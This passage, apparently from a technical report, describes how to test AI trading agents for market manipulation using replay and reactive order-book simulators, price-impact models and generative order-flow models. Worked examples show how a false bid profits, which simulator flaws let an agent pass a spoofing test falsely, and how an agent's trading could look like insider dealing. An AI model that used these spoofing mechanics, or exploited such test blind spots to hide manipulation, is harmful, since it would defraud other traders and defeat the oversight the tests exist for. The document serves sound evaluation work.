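The fourth step, deciding whether the agent's order would have been filled, takes some inference because the order wasn't in the market that day. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (Maciejewski, 2026) describes a simulator that does this for a year of trading in S&P 500 futures. Suppose the agent bids for 100 shares at $10.00, where 300 shares are already waiting, and another trader's bid for 50 then joins the queue behind it. If the recording shows a sale reaching that later bid, the simulator counts the agent's 100 as filled, since the exchange would have filled them first.

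Replays differ in how the agent's trades affect the book. In Maciejewski's simulator, the book continues as recorded. In Balch and colleagues' simulator, a matching engine removes the shares the agent bought, so the price jumps and then comes back as recorded orders refill the book. Neither design changes what the recorded traders do next. They chose their orders in response to a book without the agent, and the data don't include the orders they would have sent had it been there.

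Researchers who use replays know this. Maciejewski warns that every cost he reports excludes the market's reaction. Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, call their own replay "frictionless". Using order-book data from the exchange Binance, they trained agents to sell 20 units of bitcoin, about as much as the bids at the ten best prices would usually absorb together (the median was 20.9 units). Yet selling everything at once cost only 0.21 basis points on average, or $21 on a sale of $1 million. One group of learned policies reduced the cost to 0.01 basis points, which the researchers say was possible only because the replay gave no feedback.

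If the replay lets the agent sell a large holding at almost no cost, manipulation could save it little money, so the test gives it little reason to manipulate.

### The same false bid in two markets

The order book from the first section has bids for 1,200 shares and offers for 1,200, with a best bid of $10.00 and a best offer of $10.02. The agent is trying to sell 100 shares. It first places a bid for 2,000 shares at $9.99, which it plans to cancel.

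Suppose the next recorded messages in the replay are a new bid for 100 shares at $9.98 and the cancellation of 50 shares offered at $10.03. The replay repeats both as they happened on the day. The best bid is still $10.00, so the agent sells its 100 shares for $1,000, the same amount it would have received without the false bid, and then cancels that bid.

Now suppose that some background agents in a reactive simulator expect the price to rise whenever bids make up more than 60% of the waiting shares, and then bid one cent above the best bid. The false bid raises that proportion from 50% to 73% (3,200 of 4,400), so one of them bids for 100 shares at $10.01. The tested agent sells to it for $1,001, then cancels the false bid for 2,000 shares. It has gained one dollar, and the book is balanced again, so the agent can repeat the process.

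| Test market | Proceeds without the false bid | Proceeds with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Reactive, some background agents read the book | $1,000 | $1,001 | $1 |
| Reactive, no background agent reads the book | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

An agent that learned in the replay would find the false bid useless, so it would pass. In a live market, a bid for 2,000 shares might attract a large seller who trades through the $10.00 bids and fills it. The recorded sellers don't react to the bid, so the replay underestimates both how much spoofing earns and how much it can lose.

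The same problem affects any conduct that works by influencing others. Tacit collusion needs rivals who respond to a price cut, and recorded rivals don't. Wash trades may not be possible either. Maciejewski's simulator matches each of an algorithm's orders against the recording, so its own buy and sell orders cannot trade with each other. Two copies of a policy that would regularly trade with each other on a real exchange would never do so in this simulator.

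### What replay is still good for

Some manipulation works even if other traders don't react. Buying every share on offer just before the close raises the last price, and a replay with a matching engine would reproduce that. The replay could therefore catch an agent banging the close, if the test also included the derivative contract that settles on that price.

Replay is also useful for finding malfunctions and false alarms. Real order flow contains bursts, gaps and odd sequences that a simulator's designer might not think to include. A tester can run an honest market maker through a month of it and count the surveillance software's alerts. If the replay system uses the same code as live trading, as Maciejewski's does, the tested program is less likely to differ from the deployed one.

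Replay can also catch a finished policy that already spoofs, though the absence of false bids is much weaker evidence.

### How ABIDES simulates a market that reacts

Academic researchers often build reactive markets with ABIDES, an open-source simulator designed for research on AI in trading (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019). Every participant, including the exchange, is an agent, and agents communicate only by sending messages. A central program queues these messages by delivery time. It delivers the earliest one, lets the recipient act on it, adds any new messages to the queue, and repeats until the simulated day ends.

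The exchange agent keeps the order book and matches orders. Background agents wake up during the day, request current prices or the depth of the book from the exchange, and send orders. The agent under test takes part in the same way.

ABIDES stores a message delay for every pair of agents, adds some random variation, and separately accounts for the time an agent needs to decide. These delays affect how risky spoofing is. Suppose messages between the agent and the exchange take two milliseconds each way, and the agent needs one millisecond to decide. If a seller uses up the bids at $10.00 that protected the false bid, the agent finds out after two milliseconds, and its cancellation arrives after five. Any sell order that arrives before the cancellation can fill the false bid. If the simulated delays are much longer than the real ones, spoofing looks more dangerous than it is, and an agent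 trained there might avoid it for that reason alone.

ABIDES also lets a tester run the same day twice, with and without the false bid. Each agent has its own stream of random numbers, which doesn't change if another agent behaves differently. So if the background agents send different orders in the two runs, the false bid or its consequences caused the difference.

To use ABIDES for both kinds of test, Balch and colleagues wrote an agent that replays recorded orders to the exchange agent. In the replay, a test agent bought twice as many shares as were available at the best offer. The midpoint jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. They repeated this at 100 moments and did the same with sales. After the sales, the price returned completely.

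In the reactive version, the test agent bought everything on offer within 1% of the best price from a market of 100 background agents. This time the midpoint settled at a new level. Balch and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- the purchase had thinned out the book;
- the background agents now held different numbers of shares, and so valued the next one differently;
- some of them would accept the new market price if it was close enough to the price they wanted.

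The two tests used different order sizes, so the experiment compares the shape of the response rather than its size. Balch and colleagues found the lasting effect closer to existing models of market impact, but did not conclude that either method was better, since nobody can run a real market with and without the same order. They also studied only genuine purchases and sales. Their background agents don't consider how many shares are waiting in the book, so a spoofing test in this reactive market would have given the result in the last row of the table above.

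It is therefore hard to tell from the software's name whether a test market reacted. ABIDES can either replay history or simulate a market that reacts. According to Ardaiz and colleagues, JAX-LOB, a matching engine that runs on graphics processors, can also process either recorded messages or messages from agents that respond. A regulator who reads that a firm tested its agent "in ABIDES" still needs to know where the other orders came from.

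### Which background agents a false bid can fool

The usual background agents differ in the information they use. Several of those below come from *Get Real* (2019), a paper about making simulated order books realistic.

| Background agent | What it bases its orders on | Direct response to a large bid just below the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-intelligence trader | Its own estimate of the value, with a random margin | None |
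| Value trader | The gap between the market price and its own valuation | None |
| Momentum trader | The last 20 midpoints compared with the last 50 | None, unless someone else moves the midpoint |
| Market maker in *Get Real* | Quotes on both sides every ten seconds, in random sizes | None |
| Heuristic-belief trader | Which recent orders traded and which did not | Bids higher |
| Order-book-imbalance trader | The balance of bids and offers | Trades as if the price will rise |

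With a momentum trader, the kind of false order matters too. A bid for 2,000 shares at $9.99 doesn't move the midpoint, but a false bid at $10.01 raises it by half a cent, and a few of those could start the trader buying.

Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, studied the first and fifth types in a simulated market with a spoofer. Their heuristic-belief trader estimates the chance that a bid at price P will be filled as

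f(P) = (T + A) / (T + A + R),

where T is the number of recent bids at P or lower that traded, A is the number of recent offers at P or lower, and R is the number of recent bids at P or higher that went unfilled. It then chooses the price that maximises its expected gain, which is f(P) times the difference between its valuation and P.

A false bid is meant to go unfilled, so it adds to R. If T + A is 6 and R is 2, the trader estimates a 75% chance that its bid will be filled. Four more unfilled bids lower that to 50%, and the trader may offer more. An order that has waited only briefly counts as a fraction of an unfilled one. Zero-intelligence traders don't make this calculation, and Wang and Wellman report that spoofing had no effect on markets made up entirely of them.

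Wang and Wellman's spoofer kept a bid for 200 units one price step below the best bid. On average, the book held only 12 units on each side in markets with 28 traders and 30 units in markets with 65. The other traders traded single units, and the spoofer could cancel instantly, so its false bids never traded. Wang and Wellman ran 20,000 pairs of simulations for each setting, one with the spoofer and one without.

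Prices rose in every market that included heuristic-belief traders. With 28 traders, the average rise was at most about 40 units on a price of around 100,000, or 0.04%. It was smaller with 65 traders. The rise tended to grow where heuristic-belief traders were the majority, as they confirmed one another's mistake, but other traders partly corrected it where they were the minority.

Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) measured how much manipulation reduced traders' combined gains from trade. In markets with 28 traders, the heuristic-belief traders together lost 184 units on average, while the zero-intelligence traders gained 19 because they could sell at the inflated prices. The net loss of 165 is about 0.9% of the 18,389 units that ideal trading would have produced. With 65 traders, the first group lost 238 and the second gained 40, a net loss of about 0.5%.

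Spoofing added little to the spoofer's profit. The spoofer bought below the long-run average price and sold above it, which was profitable even without false bids because prices tended to return to that average. In the smaller markets, it made 201.8 on average without spoofing and 206.1 with it. In the larger ones, it made 46.3 and 50.5. The increases were statistically significant, but a tester who looked only at total profit could easily miss them. An agent that learns from its own noisy profits might miss them too, and pass the test for that reason.

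### How the choice of background agents decides the verdict

Spoofing will not be profitable in a simulator filled only with zero-intelligence traders, because they don't watch the balance of the order book. It is easy to build such a market by mistake, since these traders are simple to program and many simulators already include them. Adding a few traders who read the book can be enough to make spoofing profitable. The market in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) contained 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders and 10 order-book-imbalance traders, and only those 10 watched the balance of the book. A scripted spoofer made money at their expense with a range of settings.

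Wang and Wellman's results give a reasonable argument for including traders who read the order book. They gave traders eleven strategies and looked for mixtures in which nobody would do better by switching, rather than choosing the mix themselves. Book readers remained in most of the nine kinds of market they tried, and usually remained, in smaller numbers, when traders could adapt to the spoofer. But in two of the nine, with 28 traders and large swings in value, everyone chose to ignore the book, so a tester who simulated one of those markets would find that spoofing never worked.

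Simulated traders can also be easier to fool than traders on the real exchange, which could cause false alarms. Wang and colleagues designed versions of the heuristic-belief trader that are harder to mislead, including one that ignores orders at the price levels where a spoofer is likely to place them. Real trading firms have presumably also learned to resist at least crude spoofing.

How much of the order book background agents can see also matters. Wang and colleagues found that hiding the best few price levels from traders considerably reduced the effect of false bids. A simulator that shows its traders less of the book than the real exchange does would therefore make spoofing look less effective than it is.

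A book that is too deep would do the same. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was substantially less profitable in simulated markets with plenty of liquidity. *How Many Orders Does a Spoofer Need?* (2020) reports that a simulated spoofer profited when its false orders outnumbered the orders already waiting in the book. In the example above, the agent's 2,000-share bid exceeds the 1,200 shares on either side. In a book ten times as deep, the same bid would raise bids' share of the book only from 50% to 54%, and no background agent would respond.

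Before testing the agent, a tester can check for all of this by running a scripted spoofer in the simulator. *Learning Not to Spoof* does this first to confirm that spoofing is "both possible and profitable" in its market. If the scripted spoofer earns no more than an honest version of the same strategy, the market is unsuitable for testing learned spoofing, and a pass there means very little. The check is less useful for deciding how much spoofing should earn, because that depends on how real traders would respond.

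### Agents that may already know what happened

Replay has another weakness if the agent runs on a language model. The model's training text may include news reports, price tables and commentary about the replayed day, so the agent may have information about how the day ended. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, meaning that a test lets a strategy use information it could not have had at the time.

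Testers of other learning agents can avoid the problem by training and testing on different dates. Ardaiz and colleagues trained on 9 to 14 January 2023 and tested on 16 to 20 January, and their networks contained no information about either week before training. A language model trained in 2025 could already have been trained on text about both. Keeping the test days out of the firm's own training data wouldn't help, because the model's developer may have included them years earlier.

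Look-ahead bias can distort a test for manipulation as well as a strategy's measured profits. An agent that remembers that a share rose 8% in the afternoon can make money just by buying it in the morning. It therefore has less to gain from a false bid, and may pass the replay even if it would spoof on a day it did not remember. The bias can also cause a false alarm. If the agent buys heavily just before a takeover announcement it remembers, its trading looks like insider dealing, though it could not do this live.

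The bias is probably worse for agents that hold positions for hours or days than for those that trade within seconds, because a model is much more likely to have read closing prices and explanations of why a share moved than records of individual orders. But spoofing over seconds can be part of a longer plan, such as selling a large holding before a fall that the model remembers.

Removing names and dates from the replay helps only partly, since the model may still recognise a famous day from a sharp fall and recovery on a particular afternoon. A tester can ask the model about the replayed days before the test and drop any that it describes correctly, although a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model knows nothing about that day. A reactive simulator avoids the problem if it generates days that never happened, but if it starts from a real day's prices, the model may still recognise them.

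The simplest remedy is to replay only days after the model's training data ends, with web search turned off. This leaves a short period to choose from, which might not include a day of severe stress. When the firm moves to a newer model, the old test days may fall within its training data, in which case the tester has to find new ones.

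## Setting how prices respond to the agent's orders

A reactive simulator must determine how far the price moves when the agent trades. In ABIDES, the background agents produce that movement, and the tester can learn its size only by measuring it. Other simulators start from recorded or random prices and add an impact model, a formula that shifts the price whenever the agent sends an order. The formulas below serve as impact models, and testers also need them to judge whether background agents respond realistically.

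### Three models of market impact

Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published one of the standard models in 2000. As *An overall view of key problems in algorithmic trading and recent progress* (2020) explains, it divides impact into a permanent part, which changes the price for all later orders, and a temporary part, which affects only the order that caused it. Suppose the agent trades vₖ shares at step k, with purchases positive and sales negative. Then

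Pₖ = Pₖ₋₁ + g(vₖ) + noise

Aₖ = Pₖ₋₁ + h(vₖ)

where Pₖ is the market price after the trade, Aₖ is the price the agent pays, g is permanent impact and h is temporary impact. Let g be 0.1 cents and h 0.5 cents for every 100 shares. An agent that buys 1,000 shares in one order pays 5 cents a share above the starting price, or $50 extra. If it sends ten orders of 100, it pays $5 in temporary impact and another $4.50 because its earlier orders have raised the price. Large traders split their orders for this reason.

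When Almgren and colleagues later tested the model on share trades, the data were consistent with linear permanent impact, and temporary impact grew in proportion to trade size to the power 0.6.

For a metaorder, a large trade that a firm executes as many small "child" orders, researchers usually use the square-root law. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, write it in this form:

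I(Q) = Y · σ · (Q/V)^δ, with δ ≈ 0.5

Here I(Q) is the expected relative price change, Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the day's trading volume, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change), and Y is a constant of about 0.5 in real markets. If volatility is 2%, a metaorder for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.1%, and one four times as large moves it by 0.2%.

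The evidence for the square-root law is unusually good. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) lists earlier estimates of the exponent δ, including 0.5 from about 90,000 metaorders in London and 0.7 from about 55,000 in Spain. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports that δ stays close to one half across stocks in Tokyo, where the data identify individual traders. But *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) limits the law to metaorders that are neither very fast nor very slow and make up a small share of trading. An agent that buys every share on offer in the last minute before the close is well outside that range, so applying the law to it would be a guess.

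Propagator models add what happens to the price after a trade. The basic version, as Eisler, Bouchaud and Kockelkoren (2009), in *The price impact of order book events*, give it, is

pₜ = p₀ + Σ G(t − s) · εₛ · vₛ^δ + noise

The sum runs over every earlier trade s, where εₛ is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, vₛ is the trade's size, and the propagator G sets how much of the trade's impact is left after t − s steps. Here δ applies to single trades, and Eisler and colleagues put it close to zero, so a large trade moves the price only a little more than a small one.

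G has to shrink over time because purchases tend to follow purchases. If each purchase raised the price permanently, people could predict prices from recent trades, but real prices are close to unpredictable. If the correlation between trades ℓ steps apart falls like ℓ^(−c), with c below 1, then G has to fall like ℓ^(−(1−c)/2) to keep prices unpredictable. According to studies that Nigmatulin and colleagues cite, the impact of a real metaorder falls to about two-thirds of its peak within one or two times its execution time, and to about half after ten times.

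### Why permanent impact has to be linear

*Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact* (2014) uses the term price manipulation for the dynamic arbitrage described in the first section, a round trip that leaves the trader's holding unchanged and is expected to make a profit. If a price-impact formula allows this, any trader who follows the right pattern can expect to profit.

*Price Impact* (2009) describes a 2004 proof by Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl that if impact is permanent, only a linear formula prevents an agent from profiting by buying and then selling the same amount. Suppose, for example, that an order for n units moves the price permanently by √n ticks (a tick is the smallest price step), and each order fills at the average of the price before and after it. The agent buys 100 units one at a time, then sells all 100 in a single order. The table gives prices in ticks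 above the starting price.

| Trade | Price before | Price after | Average fill | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 100 units, one at a time | 0 | 100 | 50 | −5,000 |
| Sell 100 at once, square-root impact | 100 | 90 | 95 | +9,500 |
| Sell 100 at once, linear impact of one tick a unit | 100 | 0 | 50 | +5,000 |

With square-root impact, the agent ends with no units and a profit of 4,500. With linear impact, the same round trip earns zero.

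More generally, if an order for n units moves the price by f(n), buying N units singly and selling them together earns

(N/2) · (N·f(1) − f(N))

This expression is positive if large orders move the price less than proportionally. If they move it more than proportionally, the agent can buy in bulk and sell singly, and its profit is the same expression with the sign reversed. Only linear impact, f(N) = N·f(1), makes both strategies unprofitable. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) extends the result to trades in one asset that move the price of another, so a simulator that includes both a share and a derivative on it needs linear permanent impact between them too.

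Trading costs reduce the profit but may not remove it. In the example, the agent trades 200 units in total, so costs would have to reach 22.5 ticks per unit to cancel the 4,500-tick profit.

The calculation does not depend on the agent. Tsaknaki and colleagues used permanent impact with an exponent below 1, so their formula allowed a profitable round trip before any agent started learning. If a tester uses such a formula and the real market offers no such profit, an agent that learns the round trip fails the test for something that would not work live. A linear formula has the opposite risk. It removes the profitable round trip even if the real market allows it, so the agent passes.

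*Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) describes a way around the theorem. In its model, how much each unit moves the price depends on how much the trader has already bought or sold since starting. Buying 100 units raises the price by 10 ticks however the trader splits them, and selling them brings it back down the same curve, so the round trip earns nothing. To copy this, a simulator has to track the agent's running total and fill each order along the curve. If it filled each order at the average of the first and last prices, as in the table, the agent could buy 100 units at once for 500 and sell them singly for about 666.

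### Impact that fades

Fading impact makes round trips harder to profit from, because the rise that the agent's purchases caused may be gone before it sells. Jim Gatheral studied this in 2010 with propagators of the form G(t) = t^(−γ), where a larger γ means faster fading. Lee (2026), in *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models*, summarises the results. If impact fades exponentially, only a linear formula is safe. If it fades as a power law, slow round trips that buy at one steady rate and sell at another are unprofitable only if

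δ + γ ≥ 1

Estimates from real markets lie close to this boundary. *The "double" square-root law* finds that the impact of a single child order grows as the square root of its size and fades as the inverse square root of time, so both exponents are one half.

Lee argues that this condition is not enough, and that any δ other than 1 allows a profitable round trip if the simulator applies the exponent to each trade and then fades the impact over time. Suppose impact is the square root of trading speed. The agent buys 4 units a second for one second, then sells 1 unit a second for four seconds. It has bought and sold 4 units, but the purchases pushed the price up by 2 and the sales pushed it down by 4. If the agent sells a few extra units first and then repeats this cycle quickly, it can buy the extra units back at a lower price.

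Lee's example of a profitable round trip for δ = γ = 0.5 has 129 stages, with steady selling throughout and 64 short bursts of buying towards the end. Every two-stage round trip loses money at those exponents, so a tester who tried only two-stage trades would wrongly conclude that the formula was safe. A learning agent that sends thousands of orders a day might find the more complex patterns.

The problem goes away if the simulator first adds up the faded volumes of past trades, purchases minus sales, and then takes the square root. Purchases and sales cancel out before the square root can affect them differently. Alternatively, a tester can keep the original formula and add costs. Lee finds that neither a bid-offer spread nor a cost that rises with the square of trading speed is always enough by itself, but the two together are.

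As recently as 2025, *Fredholm Approach to Nonlinear Propagator Models* called combining square-root impact with power-law fading a long-standing open problem. Lee's paper is a single-author preprint that made substantial use of generative AI, so a tester should check its claims numerically before building on them. *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014) is an older alternative that derives impact from a latent order book, the orders that traders are willing to send but have not yet sent. If the volume of these orders grows in proportion to distance from the current price, moving the price twice as far takes about four times the volume, which is the square-root law. The paper proves that no schedule of trades makes money on average in this model.

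Even when no round trip makes money, a trader with shares to buy can sometimes cut the cost by selling along the way. Aurélien Alfonsi, Alexander Schied and Alla Slynko identified this less obvious problem and called it transaction-triggered price manipulation. Suppose that impact is linear at one tick a unit, that 80% of it remains after one step and 40% after two, and that orders fill at the average price as before. The agent has to buy 100 units.

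| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy only | Buy 50 for 1,250 | Wait | Buy 50 for 2,250 | 3,500 |
| Buy, sell, buy | Buy 100 for 5,000 | Sell 100 for 3,000 | Buy 100 for 1,000 | 3,000 |

The first plan is the cheapest without a sale, but the second costs less because its sale pushes the price down before the last purchase. Alfonsi, Schied and Slynko showed that impact has to fade quickly at first and then more slowly to prevent this. If 60% were left after one step instead of 80%, the cheapest plan would be to buy 40, 20 and 40. When impact fades slowly at first, an agent whose only goal was to buy cheaply would switch between buying and selling twice in three steps. Quick reversals are on the European list of indicators of manipulation, so the agent could fail the test because of how impact fades in the simulation.

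### Orders that never trade

All these formulas take trades as input, but a spoofer does not intend a false bid to trade. If a simulator modeled price impact only with a propagator for trades, the false bid would have no impact, so no agent could learn to profit from spoofing there.

Measuring the price impact of resting orders takes more detailed data than measuring the impact of trades, and *Models for the impact of all order book events* (2011) found very few quantitative studies of it. Eisler and colleagues did one of them, using 14 NASDAQ stocks over 53 trading days in spring 2008. They sorted events at the best bid and offer into market orders (which trade immediately), new limit orders and cancellations, and noted whether each event changed the best price. On average, the price moved in the expected direction after every type of event, rising after a new bid or a cancelled offer and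 falling after a new offer or a cancelled bid.

Much of that movement comes from later events, since orders arrive in clusters. When Eisler and colleagues removed this effect, limit orders still had a clear impact, but a smaller one than market orders, particularly in stocks whose spread was usually several ticks. Their data did not cover orders behind the best prices, and they did not sort events by size. The study therefore supports giving resting orders some impact, but it does not show how much a bid for 2,000 shares one cent below the best bid should have.

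*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) covers both order size and distance from the best price in cryptocurrency markets. A neural network trained on bitcoin order books predicted the largest short-term price moves after orders of at least $50,000 within several basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the best price. Orders did not have to be at the best price to have an effect. For ether orders, the pattern was irregular. The paper suggests this is because it is easier to spoof ether with bitcoin orders than bitcoin with ether orders. A simulator with only one of the two assets would miss spoofing of one asset with orders in the other.

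Both studies measured how prices moved after ordinary orders, many of them presumably genuine. Other traders cannot at first tell a false bid from a genuine one, so these estimates are a fair starting point for an agent's first few false bids. By the fiftieth, some traders would have noticed the pattern, so the estimates are probably too high.

Cancellations need a price impact too. If a new bid raises the simulated price by half a cent and its cancellation does nothing, an agent can place and cancel ten bids and raise the price by 5 cents without trading. The theorems about round trips cover only trades, so they don't rule this out. The tester has to check separately that the price comes back after a cancellation.

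### Adding feedback to the queue-reactive model

Huang, Lehalle and Rosenbaum introduced the queue-reactive simulator in 2015. It generates orders at random, with probabilities that depend on the state of the order book. Resting orders therefore affect later events without a separate impact formula, which makes this type of simulator attractive for a spoofing test.

The 2015 model was memoryless, so the probability of the next event depended only on the current book. A metaorder moved the price by using up the orders in its way, but once it ended, nothing in the model pulled the price back from its peak. When Nigmatulin and colleagues tested a queue-reactive model of this kind on AMD shares, they found little impact even during the metaorder, with Y at 0.09 instead of about 0.5.

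Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, published a version with feedback in March 2026. It reduces the book to the spread and the imbalance at the best prices:

Imb = (shares at the best bid − shares at the best offer) / (shares at both)

They estimated how likely each event was in each state from two years of data on four US stocks priced at around $30. They then added a running total of recent trades:

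φₜ = Σ G(t − tₖ) · εₖ · √Vₖ, with G(t) = (1 + t/τ)^(−3/2) and τ = 50 seconds

Here tₖ is the time of trade k, Vₖ its size and εₖ its direction, as before. A trade keeps 35% of its initial weight after 50 seconds and 12.5% after 150. φ is positive when purchases have recently outweighed sales. The simulator then multiplies the probability of a sale by e^(mφ), with m = 0.036, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If φ is 10, the multiplier is 1.43. The extra sales continue after the metaorder ends, until φ has faded, and pull the price back.

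Noble and colleagues tested this on 500,000 simulated metaorders. With feedback, the price rose less than proportionally during the metaorder and fell part of the way back afterwards. Without feedback, impact grew linearly and stayed at its peak.

They chose m to match a theoretical curve that they describe as illustrative. The curve falls to 41% of its peak one execution period after the metaorder ends, and to 15% after ten periods. For real markets, Nigmatulin and colleagues cite about two-thirds and a half at the same points. A tester who aimed for the same curve could therefore make impact fade too quickly. Noble and colleagues recommend using a firm's own execution data where they exist.

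The feedback also counts only trades, so resting orders affect the simulation only through the imbalance at the best prices. In the order book from the first section, with 300 shares at the best bid and 200 at the best offer, the imbalance is 0.2. The false bid for 2,000 shares at $9.99 doesn't change the imbalance, so it has no effect on the simulation. At $10.00, the same bid would raise the imbalance to 0.84. An agent could therefore learn to spoof at the best price, where sellers need to fill only 300 shares before they reach its bid. It would not learn the safer version one cent lower, which might well work on a real exchange. The tester could fix this by including deeper price levels in the imbalance, but would then need enough data to estimate the probabilities again.

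### Checking the impact model before the test

Nigmatulin and colleagues designed their benchmark for neural simulators, which the next section covers, but its procedure works for any reactive market. They send a metaorder of 100 child orders into the simulated market, making up 10% of the trading while it lasts, and measure the price path. They run it once as a purchase and once as a sale, and take half the difference:

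I = ½ · (I_buy − I_sell)

Any drift that would have happened anyway cancels out. To measure fading, they send a shorter metaorder of 10 child orders and then watch the price for ten times as long as the metaorder took to execute.

They also repeat the main run as a blind control, in which the agent's orders fill as usual but the model that generates everyone else's orders receives no information about them. The remaining price change is mechanical, caused by using up orders in the book, and the difference between the two runs is the other participants' reaction. A false bid that never trades doesn't need a blind control, because running the same simulated day with and without the bid, as ABIDES allows, already isolates the reaction.

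The method used to measure price impact also needs testing. Nigmatulin and colleagues ran theirs on replayed data, which cannot react to orders, and on replays with a known impact formula added. They also ran 500 trials with no impact, and the method detected none. With fewer than five trading days, their error ranges were often narrow but contained the full-sample value only 40% to 68% of the time.

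Deciding how quickly impact should fade is harder, because prices alone may not show it. *Is price-impact decay statistically identifiable by propagator estimation?* (2026) argues that if prices are unforecastable, the estimated propagator has to decay. If so, a decaying estimate is weak evidence that a trade's impact really fades. A tester can also count the same reaction twice. Eisler and colleagues explain that impact appears to fade partly because other traders send limit orders in response to a trade. If the background agents already send such orders, adding a fading formula estimated from trade data makes the price return too quickly.

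The last check is for free profits. The tester should run both simple and many-stage scripted round trips, with the simulator's own fees and spread, and confirm that they lose money on average. The table shows which way each fault tends to bias the verdict, assuming the agent learns in the simulator.

| Fault in the simulated market | Effect on the agent | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Trades have too little lasting impact | Pushing a price, for example at the close, earns too little to learn | False pass |
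| Trades have too much lasting impact | Pushing a price pays more than it would live | False alarm |
| Temporary impact is too high | The extra trades that manipulation needs cost too much | False pass |
| Impact fades too quickly | The price returns before the agent can profit from moving it | False pass |
| Impact fades too slowly | The agent has more time to trade at a price it has moved | False alarm |
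| A round trip of ordinary trades makes money | The agent learns a trick that exists only in the formula | False alarm |
| Large resting orders have no effect | False bids earn nothing | False pass |
| The price does not return after a cancellation | The agent can move the price by placing and cancelling orders | False alarm |

Some of these settings will stay uncertain even after careful measurement, particularly the impact of resting orders, so the tester can repeat the whole test with a low, a middle and a high value. If the agent spoofs only when a 2,000-share bid moves the price by more than half a cent, the firm can compare that threshold with how far a similar bid moves the price on the exchange where it wants to trade.

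## Using simulators learned from order data

Few studies have measured how prices respond to resting orders, so a tester who writes an impact formula has to guess at the response that matters most for spoofing. A generative order-flow model is a neural network that learns from recorded orders and then produces new ones, based on what has just happened in the book. If the agent places a large bid, the network generates the kind of orders that usually followed large bids in the past. The tester doesn't need to choose a formula or decide how many background agents read the book.

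The simulator's reaction to a trader can still be wrong. Until recently, researchers mostly checked whether the generated orders looked real, which is easier than checking whether they respond to that trader as a real market would.

### How a network produces orders

Most current generators borrow their method from language models, which break text into units called tokens and learn to predict the next one. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026) uses exchange messages that record the type of event, the price, the size and the time since the previous message. A limit order's price is recorded as its distance in ticks from the best quote on the other side. In the order book from the first section, the false bid for 2,000 shares at $9.99 would become something like "buy limit order, 3 ticks, 2,000 shares, 0.2 seconds".

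During training, the network receives a recorded sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimisation program then adjusts the network to make the token that really came next more probable. To simulate a market, the software repeats these steps:

1. The network receives the recent messages and, in some designs, the state of the book.
2. It assigns probabilities to the possible next messages, and the software draws one at random.
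3. A matching engine processes the order and updates the book.
4. If the agent acts, its order goes to the matching engine and also joins the recent messages.
5. The network generates the next message from a history that now includes the agent's order.

The market reacts to the agent only because the fourth step adds the agent's orders to the network's input. If the software sent those orders to the matching engine but left them out of the input, they would still trade, but the network would generate everyone else's orders as if the agent weren't there. A tester could easily make this mistake and miss it, because the agent's fills would look normal.

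### From adversarial networks to large order models

An early design was the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces orders, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) studied one called LOBGAN in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*. Its input is a short list of measurements from the last 30 seconds, such as the spread and the balance of bids and offers.

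By 2023, other researchers were predicting messages token by token. *MarketGPT* (2024) put such a model inside an event simulator but left experiments on trading against it to future work. *Controllable Financial Market Generation with Diffusion Guided Meta Agent* (2024) introduced diffusion models to this field. These models learn to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps. The diffusion model in *Painting the market* (2025) has trouble with large-tick stocks, whose smallest price step is large compared with the share price.

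Later models were larger. *MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator from Microsoft Research Asia with two networks. The first generates individual orders, and the second generates the overall pattern of orders for the next minute. The largest version of the first network has 1.02 billion parameters and was trained on 32 billion tokens. A simulated clearing house matches the generated orders with any that the user sends. *M3* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 31.9 billion order events from 800 Chinese shares.

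These models receive different amounts of information about the book, which may affect how they respond to a false bid. MarS supplies the volumes at ten price levels on each side with every order. M3 supplies the book once, at the start, and afterwards the network receives only the sequence of orders. If the agent's bid rests for a long time in a model like M3, the message that announced it may be thousands of messages old, and the bid may influence new orders less than a large bid would in a real book.

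### Scoring how real the orders look

*LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard way to compare generated orders with real ones. It measures how far apart the two are in the distributions of statistics such as the spread, the volume in the book, the time between messages and the time before traders cancel an order. It also trains a separate network to tell real order books from generated ones. A score of 0.5 means that the network does no better than chance, and 1 means that it is always right. The network scored 0.83 on generated trading in Google shares and about 1 on the output of an older statistical model.

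Nagy and colleagues tested five models, the best of which had 35 million parameters and was trained on a year of data. All five became less realistic the longer they ran, because each generated order becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors build up. An agent that takes an afternoon to sell a large holding would do most of its trading after the simulated market had drifted away from realistic behavior.

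LOB-Bench tests price responses by comparing how far the price moves, on average, after six types of event in real and generated data. The average gap was 2.45 for the best model and 126 for one of the others, whose prices had drifted far from realistic levels. But this test covers only events at the best bid and offer, so it would not score the response to a bid one cent below the best bid. It also averages over orders that the model generated, and an outside agent may send orders that the model would rarely produce.

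Coletta and colleagues distinguish "realism in isolation", when the simulator runs alone, from "interactive realism", when someone trades in it. A historical replay is perfectly realistic in isolation but doesn't react to trades. A manipulation test needs interactive realism, but LOB-Bench mainly measures realism in isolation.

### Scoring how the market reacts

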